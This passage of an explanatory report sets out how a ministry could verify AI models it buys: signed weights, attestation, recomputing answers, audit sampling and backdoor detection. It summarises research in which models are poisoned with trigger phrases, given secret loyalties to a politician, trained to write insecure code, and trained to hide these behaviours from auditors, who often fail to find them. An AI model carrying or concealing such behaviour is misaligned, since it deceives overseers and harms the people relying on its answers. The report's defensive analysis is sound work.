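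A supplier signs a model by using a private key to sign a hash of its files. As *Sentry* (2025) explains, a matching hash shows that nobody tampered with the files on the way. It doesn't show that the model was harmless when the supplier signed it.

Suppliers have begun to sign their models. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue using a common format, the OpenSSF Model Signing specification, but that enforcing the signature check on the servers that download them is still manual. The check is tempting to skip because large models take a long time to hash. Hashing a terabyte at 2 gigabytes per second adds more than eight minutes to every restart, which is one reason *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes running the check on the accelerator.

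The file that runs is often not the one the supplier signed. To save memory, operators *quantise* a model, which means storing each weight in fewer bits, and this produces a new file with a new hash. Smith and Ingram warn that attackers can exploit this conversion, because the small rounding changes can trigger a hidden behaviour that the original model doesn't show. So the ministry needs to know that the converted file came only from the approved original.

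Repeating a model's conversion and comparing the results can show a mismatch even when nobody has altered the model. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) found that honest conversions of the same model with one version of llama.cpp produced three different files, depending on how the program had been compiled, and the published file matched none of them. One compiler setting removes the variation on the machines tested, though it was not yet the default in September. The paper recommends that whoever converts a model should sign a list of the exact inputs and build settings, so that others can reproduce the file. A ministry that does its own conversions can adopt this now. It is harder to prove in general that one model derives from another. LASR, a British AI security programme, was still asking companies for ways to do this with certainty when it issued its call for proposals, *AI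 Supply Chain Security*, in December 2025.

A signature on the weights also does not cover the files and settings used with them. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) demonstrates an attack through the templates that wrap each prompt, which people usually treat as ordinary settings and edit after signing. Signing the weights, templates and other settings together, and checking them when the model runs, would prevent that attack. It would also detect an administrator's change to the river assistant's standing instructions that told it to leave engineering units out of its summaries.

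Even a complete signature covers only files, and an administrator of an ordinary server can change the weights in memory after the signature is checked. Attestation, the hardware's signed report of what it is running, extends the check to the running system. The report normally covers the software loaded when the machine starts. The weights are loaded later, so the approved program must itself hash them before use. The UK government wants attestation to cover weights and agent components as well as software, and is looking for practical ways to introduce it in AI clusters. An attestation report is only as reliable as the hardware that produces it, and someone with a stolen signing key can produce a validly signed report for a machine that is running something else.

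### Recomputing the answers

A ministry can also check the model's outputs by rerunning a sample of analysts' questions on a second machine that has the approved weights and a different administrator. The second machine needs to get the questions from the analysts' side and have its own copies of the instructions and documents. If it takes them from the suspect server, any tampered inputs will lead it to the same wrong answer.

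Comparing answers is difficult because two machines running the same unaltered model can give different ones. Computers round after each addition, so the result depends on the order in which they add. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A GPU adds thousands of numbers for each step of a calculation, in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many requests it is handling at once. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model with 235 billion weights, run 1,000 times on the same input with random choice switched off, gave 80 different answers.

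Their own method, DiFR, tolerates these differences. A model gives each possible next token *i* a score *ℓ*ᵢ. The software adds random noise *g*ᵢ, scaled by a setting *T* called the temperature, and picks the token with the highest value of

*z*ᵢ = *ℓ*ᵢ + *T* × *g*ᵢ.

If the server and the checking machine start from the same random seed, they add the same noise and should nearly always pick the same token. In the tests, more than 98% of tokens matched. When the server picked token *s* but the checking machine would have picked token *c*, the checking machine records the gap *z*_c − *z*_s. Rounding errors mostly produce small gaps, and a different model produces larger ones.

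Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion weights. They scored each check on how well it distinguished altered output from honest output while wrongly flagging at most 1% of honest batches. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, DiFR scored above 0.999 at recognising a model cut down to 4 bits per weight, using only 300 tokens. Detecting a subtler change, compression of only the model's cache of intermediate results, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. With a mixture of GPU types, the basic version of the check couldn't reliably detect the slightest changes to the largest model, such as a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. A ministry can avoid most of this problem by buying identical machines for running and checking the model.

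These tests mostly concern a provider who saves money by running a cheaper version of the right model. *IMMACULATE* (2026) tests for substitution of a different model, such as running an 8-billion-weight Llama model in place of the 70-billion-weight one. It leaves out models that use only part of their weights for each token, because the larger ones cost too much to run. Many of the biggest models work this way, and a ministry that wants to check one has to pay for a second machine large enough to hold it.

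More recent work suggests that the ministry may not have to tolerate any difference. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that differences that look random usually aren't. Two machines with the same type of GPU, the same software and the same number of simultaneous requests gave results identical to the last bit. The exceptions were some models with compressed weights, whose software adds numbers in whatever order they arrive. Most of the conditions stay fixed while a server runs, so the only extra thing it has to record at each step is the number of requests in progress. Earlier methods instead forced the GPU to add in a fixed order, which reduced its throughput by about 20%.

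Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the arithmetic of four NVIDIA GPU types on an ordinary processor, and checked it on a complete pass through a model with 4 billion weights. With it, a ministry could in principle check a server without owning the same GPU. For now, the program needs a detailed description of each chip and piece of software, so using the same GPU is probably simpler.

Cryptographic proofs of correct computation would remove the need to rerun the computation, but they are still far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues quote an estimate that proving a 2,000-token reply from a 13-billion-weight model would take about 18 days.

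### How many answers to check

Suppose an attacker alters a fraction *α* of all answers, chosen at random, and the ministry recomputes *n* of them. The chance that it misses every altered answer is (1 − *α*)ⁿ. To keep that chance below *δ*, the ministry needs roughly

*n* ≥ (1/*α*) × ln(1/*δ*),

a formula that also appears in *VeriLLM* (2025). If the attacker alters 0.1% of answers and the ministry wants a 95% chance of catching at least one, then *n* is 1,000 × ln 20, or about 3,000.

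Checking the sample takes little extra computing. If a thousand analysts each request twenty summaries a day, the model produces 20,000 answers, so 3,000 is 15% of one day's work. Checking an answer is typically three to five times as fast as generating it, because the second machine can process the finished text all at once. The check therefore adds about 3–5% to that day's computing, or a much smaller share of each day's if the ministry spreads the sample over a month.

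This calculation assumes that the check makes no errors. If the check wrongly flagged 1% of unaltered answers, a sample of 3,000 containing three altered answers would produce about 30 false alarms. Somebody would have to investigate every flagged answer, and after a few weeks of false alarms might stop looking carefully. This is the best practical argument for exact recomputation, where any mismatch is a reason to investigate.

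The calculation also assumes that the attacker picks answers at random, but the bribed administrator wants to alter one particular answer, on the morning of the crossing. If the ministry recomputes a random 15% of answers, it has a 15% chance of checking that one, and the result may arrive after the bridges have been built. The ministry can improve its chances by also rechecking every answer that an officer is about to act on.

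Sampling will probably also miss a change that acts only on a rare trigger. If the altered model misbehaves only when a report names one brigade, almost every sampled answer will be correct. Comparing the model's internal numbers exactly should still expose edited weights, because an edit usually shifts those numbers a little even when the answer is the same. This comparison won't help if the administrator sends only selected questions to an altered copy and the rest to the approved one. It also won't help if the model learned the behaviour in training, because the checking machine then has the same fault and will give the same wrong answers.

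### How little it takes to plant a behaviour

Poisoning a model takes surprisingly little text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch on text that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which were meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

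These results suggest that larger models are easier to poison, since a larger training set gives an outsider more places to insert the same 250 documents. Researchers had often assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained an existing 8-billion-weight model further, so a ministry that tunes a model on its own documents faces the same risk on a smaller scale. Later training on clean text slowly weakened a planted behaviour in one of their experiments.

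Producing gibberish is a much simpler behaviour than playing down one brigade while summarising everything else properly. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) needed fewer than 1,000 examples to plant a fixed response to a fixed trigger, but far more training to plant a subtler loyalty to one politician. An outsider with a few web pages would therefore struggle to produce the brigade behaviour, but a supplier can use as many examples as it likes.

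Looking for poison in the training data works better than looking for it in the finished model. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate samples of the data for suspicious content. It picked out poisoned examples even when they made up about 3% of the total, though with more mistakes than at higher concentrations. A ministry can do this with its own tuning data but rarely sees a commercial supplier's. Removing most of the poison may also not be enough, since *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that diluting poisoned data with clean data can sometimes strengthen its effect. With an ordinary assistant prompt, its retrained models gave bad answers 3.2–5.9% of the time, compared with 4.3% for the model before retraining, so a routine test would have shown nothing wrong.

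### How often auditors find one

Detection works best when a fixed trigger produces a fixed response. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for such triggers without knowing them in advance. An altered model tends to repeat fragments of the text used to plant the behaviour, and its internal attention concentrates on the trigger in a recognisable pattern. Part of a trigger is often enough to produce the response, which makes the search easier. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 altered models (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as one in five. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights.

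The scanner needs the weights, so a ministry can't use it if the supplier keeps them hidden. It also depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoor they had planted themselves. Their alternative method trains a clean public model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then looks for prompts on which the two still differ. On the planted backdoors they tried, mostly in models with about 7 billion weights, it ranked prompts related to the trigger well above chance. An analyst still has to read the top-ranked prompts and work out what they have in common.

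Broader behaviours, such as flattery or a bias towards one country, are harder to identify. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of a 70-billion-weight Llama model, each given one of 14 hidden behaviours and then trained not to admit it. An AI investigator that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best additional tool raised that to 58%. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) later reached 59% with an add-on that trains a model to describe what it has learned, compared with 53% for the next-best tool in their tests. These scores are somewhat inflated because the investigator had ten guesses per model. They also don't measure false alarms, because every model had a hidden behaviour.

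Another approach is to train a second model on the suspect model's answers and question this copy. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, found that copies learned the hidden behaviour more readily than they learned to conceal it. An auditor given three answers identified at least the topic of the behaviour in 78% of attempts with the copies, compared with 38% with the originals. The gain was much smaller for models more strongly trained to conceal the behaviour, which a serious adversary would presumably supply.

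Auditors did worst at detecting a narrow behaviour that serves somebody in particular, the case closest to the river example. Lamerton and Roger trained models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only with users who already held extreme views. The models did so in about 70% of suitable conversations. Auditors using five standard ways of questioning the models found the loyalty 0% of the time, even when they knew what triggered it. When they knew who benefited, the best detection rate was 17%.

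False alarms are also a problem here. In *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors*, Wang and Mannby (2026) trained a 7-billion-weight model to write insecure code when its prompt suggested that it was working with other AI agents. An AI auditor concluded that the altered model had a hidden policy in ten out of ten runs, but reached the same conclusion about a clean model in nine out of ten. Asking the auditor for the specific trigger distinguished the two models much better. Given samples of code written with and without such prompts, it named the right trigger in nine runs on the altered model and in none on the clean one.

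The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, ran a programme called TrojAI from 2019 to find hidden behaviours in AI models. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) concludes that searching the weights for statistical oddities works much less well on large models, and calls large language models a "security crisis". Microsoft's results, published twelve days later, are more encouraging, but only for fairly small models with simple triggers. None of these detection rates comes from a model with more than 70 billion weights, and the largest models have at least ten times as many.

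TrojAI also found that models can develop faults of this kind without any attacker, by learning false shortcuts from their data. A ministry that finds such a fault therefore can't assume that the supplier put it there. It also can't safely repair the model, because Reese and colleagues regard the complete removal of planted behaviours as an unsolved problem. Some specialised training has reduced these behaviours in experiments, but rejecting the model is safer if the ministry has an alternative.

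### What acceptance tests can establish

Before deploying a model, a ministry can test how well it does ordinary work, how often it refuses requests, and how it responds to known attacks. The results hold only for the configuration tested, so the ministry should test the converted weights with the real instructions and filters, on the machines that will run them. It should keep the model's answers as a reference for later checks.

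The sampling formula also applies to tests. If a model passes 3,000 tests without a fault, the ministry can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 0.1% of questions of the same kind as those tested. Passing more tests would not reveal a fault that appears only in response to a trigger phrase no tester types.

Testers can do better by asking what an enemy would want. The ministry knows which army is across the river, and could rewrite each of 100 past reports 30 times, naming a different brigade each time. If the summaries of the resulting 3,000 reports give one brigade less prominence than the rest, something is wrong. This test combines the kind of comparison that worked for Wang and Mannby with knowledge of who would benefit, which helped Lamerton and Roger's auditors. It would miss a trigger that combines the brigade with something else, such as a date or a place name, and there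 are soon too many combinations to test.

A pass also stops being valid when the model changes. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) shows that someone can build a model that behaves well on any fixed set of tests and becomes misaligned after a single harmless-looking training step. There is no evidence that this happens by accident, but a ministry that fine-tunes an accepted model on its own documents should repeat all the tests.

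Since acceptance tests can't rule out a hidden behaviour, the ministry also has reason to monitor the model in use. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites experiments in which simple detectors used a model's internal activity to predict that it was about to misbehave, without any information about the trigger. They scored above 99% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. A ministry could add such a detector as an alarm, but because the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves, the detector would be a poor reason to accept a model from a supplier the ministry distrusts.
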